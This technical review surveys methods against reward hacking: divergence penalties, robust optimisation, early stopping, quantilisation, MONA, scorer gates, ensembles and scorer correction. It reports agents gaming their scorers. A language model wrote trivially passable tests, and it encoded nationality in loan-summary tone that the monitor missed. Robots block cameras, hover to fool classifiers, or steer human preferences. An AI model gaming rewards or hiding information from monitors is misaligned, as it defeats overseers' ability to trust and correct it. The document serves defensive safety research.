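The usual limit is a KL penalty, which is easy to compute for a language model because both the trained policy and the reference policy give a probability for every token. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. According to Aouad and colleagues, the right KL budget depends on how much data the scorer learned from.

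Long tasks add another difficulty, because the penalty usually compares the two policies' actions one step at a time. Suppose a cleaning robot can roll through a door that locks behind it. The reference policy does this with probability 0.001 at each step, and training raises the probability to 0.01. The cost per step is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999} = 0.014 \text{ nats}.$$

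Over 500 steps, the share of episodes in which the robot locks itself in rises from 39% to 99%, and the share of its time spent behind the door rises from 21% to 80%. The robot incurs a penalty only while it is still outside, totalling about 1.4 nats per episode. Once inside, it incurs none as long as it acts as the reference policy would there. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty takes about 0.14 points off the episode's score, so a single step inside more than makes up for it if the scorer wrongly gives the room 1 point per step.

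In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found this pattern in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the score gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy's doses were close to the reference policy's but tended to be slightly lower. The small differences added up, and the simulated patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

### A penalty on unusual states

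Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a score gets less true reward than the reference policy.

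This definition excludes scores that were never good, but it also excludes some cases of scorer exploitation. In the main drawer study of *CriticHack*, for example, the robot's success rate and its wrong-drawer failures rose together. If success is the true reward, the robot was not reward hacking under this definition.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $z$ be the gain in average score over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the score under that policy, and let $g$ be the gain in true reward, measured the same way. Then

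$$g \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(z - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is zero when both policies spend their time the same way. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The method maximises the score minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the score's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is stronger when the score is less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

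The earlier example with four outcomes shows how the bound behaves. If a success counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and each attempt is treated as a single step, the correlation is 0.80. The table applies the bound to the policies that a KL penalty produced.

| $\beta$ | Success rate | KL (nats) | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain in success | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 10 points | 16 points |
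| 0.2 | 56% | 0.74 | 2.4 | 19 points | 36 points |
| 0.1 | 46% | 2.07 | 21 | None | 26 points |
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.25 | 89 | None | −15 points |

Between $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence nearly triples but $\chi^2$ rises almost ninefold. The difference comes from the extreme false positives, which made up only 1% of the reference policy's attempts. An outcome that becomes a thousand times more common contributes the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, to the KL average, but 999 to $\chi^2$. With a chi-squared penalty of the recommended strength, the best policy in this example would succeed 71% of the time, compared with at most about 58% with a KL penalty, whatever its strength.

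Nobody can list every state in a realistic task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. If a situation is ten times as common under the new policy, and the network sees equally many samples from each, it should settle on odds of ten to one. Its output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of these odds, and the agent receives the adjusted reward

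$$\hat r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}.$$

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

### Results in five environments

In the traffic simulation, the score was the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck. The pandemic score left out the political damage some decisions would cause. In the tomato-watering game, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the plants look watered. The chatbot trained on a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward.

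The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
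| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |

In the tomato game, the penalty on visits did better than training on the true reward. In the blood sugar task, it achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, so staying near a mediocre reference policy can mean losing most of the possible improvement. Results also depend on what the penalty compares. In the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached −2.18, worse than the KL penalty on actions.

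Only the chatbot had a learned scorer, and the two penalties gave nearly the same result for it. A chatbot that writes one reply finishes its task in one step, so a penalty on actions is also a penalty on visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. They also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a developer could not do.

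### Optimising for the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the score, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each of these true rewards has the form

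$$r \cdot \text{score} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\cdot W,$$

where $W$ is uncorrelated with the score. The first part contributes $rz$ to the gain. The second can do the most damage if $W$ penalises exactly those changes in the policy's behaviour that did not raise the score, which gives

$$g \ \ge\ rz - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}.$$

This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the true reward, because some reward with correlation $r$ reaches it. In the four-outcome example at $\beta = 0.2$, it guarantees a gain of 22 points, while the older bound guarantees 19. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, $z > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the newer one gives a better estimate of the gain but doesn't prove that any more policies beat the reference policy.

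Liu and colleagues tested this method in the same five environments. It achieved better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its true reward was competitive. The better worst-case returns are partly expected, because the new method maximises worst-case return. In a fairer test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method had the highest average return and the least variation over a wide range of levels.

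A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. This rules out far-fetched rewards and shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to. Its advantage shrank when the true reward contained features that were not among the known ones.

Some of the earlier method's weakness came from the discriminator. The original version updated it only a few times per round, and the policies still visited situations the reference policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return. In the pandemic and blood-sugar simulations, the discriminator detected no such visits under any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

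The correlation is also hard to know. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and chose the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. They say there is no principled way to choose the correlation yet. A developer could estimate it by labelling a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, though for a long task that would mean judging the true reward of individual steps.

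### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Another option is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a stopping point. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and treats these frequencies as coordinates in a high-dimensional space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces in this space. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space.

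If the score and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the score's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The score still rises, but the true reward may fall.

Suppose the developer knows that the score's direction and the true reward's direction differ by at most an angle $\theta$. If the policy moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the score's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction is at most $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward can fall only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ without knowing the true reward, because it is the gain in score per unit of distance divided by the largest possible gain per unit of distance. For $\theta = 30$ degrees, training should stop when a step's gain per unit of distance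 is less than half of that maximum.

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same form. With $r = \cos\theta$, it requires $z/\sqrt{\chi^2} > \sin\theta$. The main difference is that they measure distance from the reference policy, whereas the stopping rule applies to each new step.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of random rewards and mixed them to get scores at various distances from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule, this never happened, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

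Karwowski and colleagues note that the method can fail completely if the developer's value of $\theta$ is too small. It also needs the visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large environment. The method therefore seems most useful where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Quantilisation limits how much more likely an agent can make any action than it is under a base distribution. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) summarises the proposal, which is by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A $q$-quantiliser ranks the actions of the base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might be how likely a person is to take each action.

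No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, including costs that nobody has thought of, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property, since it can make a reply at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

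In the four-outcome example, picking from the top 21% gives 95% successes and 5% extreme false positives, which is much better than any KL penalty achieves. But picking from the top 1% gives only extreme false positives. The good result at 21% also depends on ordinary false positives scoring below successes, and wrong-drawer failures in the second drawer study did not.

The bound weakens quickly when the agent makes many decisions, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. For the cleaning robot, using a 0.1-quantiliser at each step could raise the chance of rolling through the door from 0.001 to 0.01, the same increase that locked it in almost every time.

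Quantilisation gives up the gains from options that the base distribution rarely includes. *When to use quantilization* argues that it beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions do much better than average. Quantilisation also needs a reasonably safe base distribution, because it can multiply the harm expected from that distribution, for example by ten.

### Rewarding one step at a time

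Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why it does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

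Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves of each step, but training no longer rewards an early step for making a later score easier to exploit.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. (Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to program badly at the start so that it had room to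 improve, which may have affected how it learned.)

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training led the model to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not notice. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

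Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training passed the rewards. However, approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone.

MONA doesn't prevent exploitation that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right outputs, and an agent can still gain by persuading its overseer that an action is a good idea. The maths solutions in Wang's study were single replies, so MONA would have left that training unchanged. MONA can help only if developers divide the task into steps that the overseer can judge.

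MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### False positives that are already common

These limits work best against behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, and do much less about false positives that it already produces often. In the main drawer study, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts, which requires only about 0.04 nats of KL divergence. The rise in success from 17% to 27% requires about 0.03, so no limit on divergence could have blocked most of the rise in failures while allowing most of the rise in success. Quantilisation that can make a behaviour up to ten times as likely gives no protection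 either, because ten times 14% is more than 100%.

Stopping early makes the rise smaller but doesn't reverse it. Under the reweighting formula, a false positive that scores higher than the average attempt becomes more common as soon as training begins.

*When to use quantilization* assumes that people may leave some failures out of a reward, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. This is reasonable for a person's own actions, but less so for a policy trained to copy them, because the copy can make mistakes that the person does not. The drawer robot, for example, had learned from demonstrations and still often opened the wrong drawer.

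The guarantees based on correlation take common false positives into account, because these lower $r$. If each false positive in the four-outcome example counts as −1, doing as much harm as a success does good, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.35 and the recommended chi-squared penalty becomes about 55% stronger. The best policy under that penalty still raises the average true reward from 0.10 to 0.39. But false positives rise from 10% to 30% of attempts, almost the same as with the weaker penalty, because they score nearly as high as successes and were common at the start.

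## Making the scorer cautious and correcting it

Keeping the agent near its reference policy leaves the scorer's errors in place. A developer can also change the scorer, either by making it withhold reward where it is likely to be wrong or by retraining it to remove known errors. The cautious approach doesn't require knowing the particular errors, but it also withholds reward from good behaviour that looks unfamiliar. Correction is more precise, but someone has to find each error first.

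### A gate for unfamiliar states

Xu and Denil dealt with reward delusion by adding a second network, a gate, which estimates whether the scorer is reliable in a given state. The agent receives the score only if the gate's output $D(s)$ exceeds 0.5:

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} \hat r(s) & \text{if } D(s) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This assumes that scores are never negative, so zero is the lowest reward. Robometer's published recipe deducts up to one point for each unfinished step, so a reward of zero would be as good as finishing, and the gate would attract the agent to unfamiliar states.

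To train the gate, a developer needs examples of reliable and unreliable states. The scorer's training states can serve as the reliable examples, because the developer can check how well the scorer fits them. Nobody has a collection of unreliable states. Labeling every state the agent visits as unreliable is the obvious substitute, but it mislabels the familiar states that the agent also visits, often more frequently as it improves. A flexible network can still tell the agent's states from the training states by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and it then rejects nearly everything, including real successes.

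Xu and Denil therefore treat the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of them that are reliable. Write $R_p^+$ for the gate's average loss on the labelled states, where the right answer is "reliable", and $R_p^-$ for its loss on the same states if the right answer were "unreliable". Finally, let $R_u^-$ be its loss on the agent's states if the right answer were always "unreliable". If the reliable states in the mixture resemble the labelled ones, they contribute $\eta R_p^-$ to $R_u^-$. Subtracting this leaves the part due to the unreliable states, so the gate's total loss is

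$$R = \eta R_p^+ + \left(R_u^- - \eta R_p^-\right).$$

Suppose the loss counts wrong answers, $\eta$ is 0.5, and a gate accepts 90% of the labelled states and 55% of the agent's states. The bracket is then $0.55 - 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.10$. Unreliable states are half of the mixture, so the gate wrongly accepts $0.10 / 0.5 = 20\%$ of them. We can calculate this without labelling any unreliable states.

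A large network can cheat this formula by memorising the labelled states. If it accepts all of them and rejects every state of the agent's, the bracket comes to −0.5, which is impossible for an error rate. Xu and Denil use a correction from earlier work on positive-unlabelled learning that replaces the bracket with

$$\max\left(-\beta,\ R_u^- - \eta R_p^-\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a small allowance for noise in the samples.

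They tested the gate on a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each method. In the lifting task, only the agent with the corrected gate performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. In the stacking task, a gate trained with the agent's states as negatives initially matched the corrected gate but then deteriorated, while the corrected gate converged to the best performance. The gate also withheld reward from a walker that had learned to hold a walking pose without moving and from a stacking arm that had learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

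The main weakness is $\eta$, whose correct value changes as the agent learns. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trying several values. When they varied it in a related imitation method, the network rejected everything if $\eta$ was too low and accepted everything if it was too high. Choosing $\eta$ would be much harder for a developer without access to the true reward. The gate also can't correct the scorer's errors on familiar kinds of attempts. The drawer robot's starting policy already opened the wrong drawer fairly often, so labelled attempts from that policy would include many such failures. If a scorer trained on them gave those failures high scores, because of wrong labels or for some other reason, the gate would probably still accept them as familiar.

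### Several scorers at once

An ensemble is a group of scorers trained separately, usually from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a sign of possible error. With $k$ members, a developer can use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\hat r_{\min} = \min_i \hat r_i, \qquad \hat r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (\hat r_i - \bar r)^2$$

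The table applies both rules to three invented replies, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Reply | Scores of the three members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit of one member | 5.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Exploit of all three | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The plain mean ranks both exploits above the good reply. Both cautious rules rank the first exploit below the good reply, but neither affects the second exploit, because the members agree on its score.

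Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold scorer as Gao and colleagues had. Cautious ensembles nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling, and did the same in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members could share errors, which policies learned to exploit.

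Shared errors also occurred in Xu and Denil's walker task. An ensemble that used the lowest score did better than a single scorer at first, but the policy soon deteriorated because it reached states where no member was reliable. This would be expected if all the members learned from the same labels. Similarly, ten scorers trained on the robot hand's single camera view would all have agreed that it was holding the ball.

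### Thresholds and one-time rewards

Huang and colleagues wanted to stop their game agents from collecting many small rewards for behaviour that only resembled the instruction. Their method, BiMI (binary mutual information), gives a reward once, when the similarity score passes a threshold, and nothing below it. They set the threshold using trajectory-instruction pairs known to match, so that at least a chosen share of real matches passes.

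That guarantee limits only how many successes the scorer misses. The number of failures it accepts depends on how the failures score. For example, Robometer's success threshold accepted wrong-drawer failures more often than successes.

BiMI therefore also reduces the reward for instructions that the scorer accepts suspiciously often. If $q$ is the threshold and $f$ is the share of time steps at which the scorer accepted the instruction under the previous version of the policy, the reward is

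$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat r \ge q] - f,\ 0\right),$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. If the scorer reports that the agent is climbing a ladder at 30% of all steps, passing the threshold earns 0.7. A scorer that accepts everything earns the agent nothing.

The table adds the new rewards to the earlier results for the similarity scorer that used only the current frame. The scorer that used recent changes showed much the same pattern.

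| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the score of the similarity bonus, but combining it with novelty barely improved on novelty alone, so it mostly stopped the scorer from hurting performance. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the combination was clearly better than either part, so the scorer seems to have supplied useful guidance. In Crafter, agents did better without the scorer than with any version of it, and reducing the reward for frequently accepted instructions made results worse, possibly because frequency alone can't distinguish instructions the scorer often accepts by mistake from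 those the agent often carries out.

Strict thresholds are most attractive when attempts are easy to generate. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on attempts that a video model simulated from the policy's actions. A vision-language model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the policy learned to copy the accepted attempts. Comparison with human labels on 40 attempts showed that the vision-language model accepted too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no.

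| Human label | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 68% of successes and 44% of failures. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, the starting policy succeeded in 22% of attempts. If the judge's error rates were the same there, only 30% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes, so the policy would mostly be copying failures.

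Guo and colleagues instead accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced false positives. A higher threshold also rejects more real successes, but this mattered less because each round produced 500 imagined attempts per task. After two rounds, the average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that copied only its successful real attempts. The training experiments did not compare thresholds, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using a higher threshold.

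### The agent's own states as negatives

The methods so far leave the scorer's errors uncorrected and try to keep the agent from benefiting from them. The states the agent visits are the easiest data to collect for correcting a scorer during training. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced event-based control, which starts with examples of success from a person. The method repeatedly retrains a classifier to distinguish these examples from the agent's current states, and rewards the agent for states classified as successes.

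A simplified version shows why this counters exploitation. With equally many examples of each kind, the best possible classifier gives a state the score

$$\hat r(s) = \frac{p_{\text{success}}(s)}{p_{\text{success}}(s) + p_{\text{agent}}(s)},$$

where the two terms are how common the state is among the success examples and among the agent's states. If the agent finds a false positive and starts to spend 20% of its time there, the state becomes common among the negatives. It never appears among the success examples, so its score falls to zero at the next update. A real success that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5.

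The method has the same problem as the naive gate, because an agent that learns the task adds its own successes to the negatives. A flexible classifier given few success examples can memorise them and reject everything else. According to Singh and colleagues, the original method usually needed on the order of 50,000 success images to learn from camera input, as well as millions of steps of experience.

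### Asking about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues added human feedback. At fixed intervals, their robot showed a person the highest-scoring state since the last question and asked whether that state was a success. They chose high-scoring states over uncertain ones for the reason given in the earlier discussion of test sets.

With an ordinary classifier, both the person's "yes" and "no" answers went into the training set, so a "no" corrected a false positive. With event-based control, a "no" added nothing because all of the agent's states were already negatives. Only a "yes" mattered, because it kept a real success from being treated as a failure, which was the main side effect of the automatic negatives.

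The table shows success rates over 10 trials on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Each task began with 80 success examples.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Agent's states as negatives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

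The combination learned each task in one and a half to four hours. The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states that the robot visited, but still had to be able to recognise success in the image. With so few trials, the results in the middle columns are uncertain, but the difference between a fixed classifier and the combination is probably not due to chance.

### Fresh labels throughout training

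Christiano and colleagues likewise collected comparisons while the agent trained. The endless Pong volleys appeared when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze scorers from finished training runs and trained new agents on them from scratch, without further labels. In some games, the new agents' predicted reward rose while their real game score collapsed.

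A corrected scorer has learned from one agent's mistakes, but a new agent could make different ones. The scorer is therefore safest with the original agent, and a developer who uses it with another should expect to collect more labels.

Guo and colleagues updated their judge less often. They fine-tuned it on human success labels from the first round of real attempts, 50 for each of five types of task, but not again for the second round. This saved labour, and the real robot's results kept improving. But the policy had changed by the second round, so the judge's error rates may have differed from those on the first policy's attempts.

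### Hard negatives

A developer can also prepare a scorer for likely mistakes before training starts by using hard negatives, which are failed examples that closely resemble successes. Lee and colleagues made hard negatives for RoboReward by changing the instruction for a successful video or cutting the video short. To find new instructions, they had a vision-language model describe the video in detail. Language models then proposed instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and a final check rejected unsuitable ones. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which counts as partial progress, or to clean the pot, which counts as no success.

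They measured the benefit by training a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. The figures are average errors on a scale from 1 to 5, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Real policy attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any generated negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The generated negatives greatly reduced the scorer's error on the whole benchmark but made no real difference on attempts by actual policies, where people had scored natural successes and failures. Lee and colleagues think the generated examples were necessary for the scorer to handle the benchmark's wider range of robots and scenes. This is plausible, but most of the benchmark's other failures came from the same generating process, although people had checked them. A scorer trained on that process has an advantage on those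 failures that it may not have on a policy's own.

The larger RoboReward model still provided a useful reward on a real robot. Training with this reward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Training with a person's success labels instead gave 75% and 90%, respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the study did not count failures with the wrong object.

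When *CriticHack* did count them, training on RoboReward made them more common. The model's scores barely depended on which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one scored an average of 4.91 out of 5, and attempts that opened the top one averaged 4.83. *CriticHack* recommends adding hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. This is sensible, but the recommendation came from finding this particular error, and the paper doesn't test a scorer trained this way.

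The researchers also tried to correct Robometer without retraining it. They subtracted its score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", which should cancel the credit for opening just any drawer. Instead, the subtraction reversed the ranking, with successes averaging −0.07 and wrong-drawer failures +0.02. This happened because Robometer scored successful middle-drawer attempts higher under the top-drawer instruction than under the middle-drawer one, and scored wrong-drawer failures slightly lower. Comparing two instructions doesn't help if the scorer doesn't connect either of them to the right object.

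### Re-rendering the scene

The correction that worked in *CriticHack* changes the images and leaves the scorer alone. Robometer gives credit when the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name, so the researchers removed that movement from what Robometer sees:

1. After an attempt, restore the simulator's saved state at each of the eight moments that Robometer judges.
2. Put every object that the instruction does not name back where it was at the start. Leave the robot and the named objects as they are.
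3. Render the camera images again and have Robometer score them with the original instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still closed. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. This corrected version of Robometer is the one that passed the check on the starting policy's attempts.

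Training confirmed the prediction. Ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong stacks to 69% in one cube arrangement. In the same arrangement, three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as when the reward was the simulator's own measure of completion. In 120 trials on the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies from ordinary Robometer training. Success rates were about equal.

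In one of two control experiments, the researchers rendered the scene again without moving the objects back. Each of the three stacking runs still ended with between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, and wrong-drawer failures again became more common in the drawer run. The improvement therefore came from resetting the objects, not from the new images alone.

The other control used a simpler rule, which set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this rule removed the reward from 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes because they had also nudged another drawer that far. Training with the rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. Re-rendering avoids this problem because a nudge no longer affects the score in either direction.

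It also means that the robot gets no penalty for disturbing other objects. A person might mind if the robot opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase, but the re-rendered images show the vase upright. The method also needs the instruction to name what should change. For "clear the table", it would put every plate back in the images before scoring. It also doesn't prevent errors about the named object, such as scoring a hand near a cube as a grasp.

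The largest practical limit is the need for a simulator that can save and restore the state of every object. The policies ran on a real arm only after training in simulation. Training on real robots would require editing the unnamed objects out of camera images, and an image-editing model could add its own errors. A developer with labels can instead fit a success classifier to them and train the policy on it. In the second drawer study, doing this with the simulator's labels raised success without making wrong-drawer failures more common.

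### Errors that nobody has found yet

Each of these corrections addresses errors that someone anticipated or that the agent has already encountered. Other errors remain, and they can matter more after a correction because the agent switches to whatever now scores highest. This happened soon after Lyu and colleagues blocked a judge's dominant loophole.

Even if a person labels 100 randomly chosen high-scoring attempts and finds no false positives, up to about 3% of such attempts could still be false positives, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the policy that produced the attempts, and more training changes which attempts the policy produces. Retraining the scorer can also change its scores in states that nobody meant to correct, so earlier tests no longer fully apply.

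### When the agent can influence what the scorer learns

Correcting the scorer during training has a further risk. The scorer learns from the agent's behaviour, so the agent may gain by steering what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

Suppose a robot sorts laundry and does not yet know whether the family wants it sorted by owner or by colour. Sorting by owner is difficult, so the robot would earn 3 points if that were the task. Sorting by colour is easy and would earn 10. If the robot asks a neutral question, the family chooses owner 80% of the time, and the robot can expect $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 10 = 4.4$ points. If it first shows them a beautiful pile sorted by colour, they choose colour 70% of the time, and it can expect 7.9. A robot that maximises its expected points will show them the pile, although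 it learns nothing more about what they originally wanted by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's choices cannot change the reward function it should expect to learn. The robot may find out more or less about the family's wishes, but the odds must stay at 80–20 on average, however it asks. A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the process to learn facts about the world that do not depend on what the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough. Without these protections, an agent may choose a course of action that is worse than another according to every reward function it considers possible.

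The robot in the example plans for what happens after its reward changes, but most of the agents in these experiments were not trained to do that. Singh and colleagues, for instance, recomputed the reward of stored experience with the current classifier, so the training algorithm gave an action no credit for making a later classifier give higher rewards. The risk is greater for an agent that keeps learning over a long deployment and receives credit for everything that follows from its actions, including changes to its scorer.

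An agent can still influence the scorer without planning to. The robot hand did this by hovering, which supplied the clips the scorer learned from. Asking a person to judge the highest-scoring states doesn't prevent this if the person makes the same mistake each time. A second camera would prevent it, because its view of the ball doesn't depend on where the hand has learned to hover.
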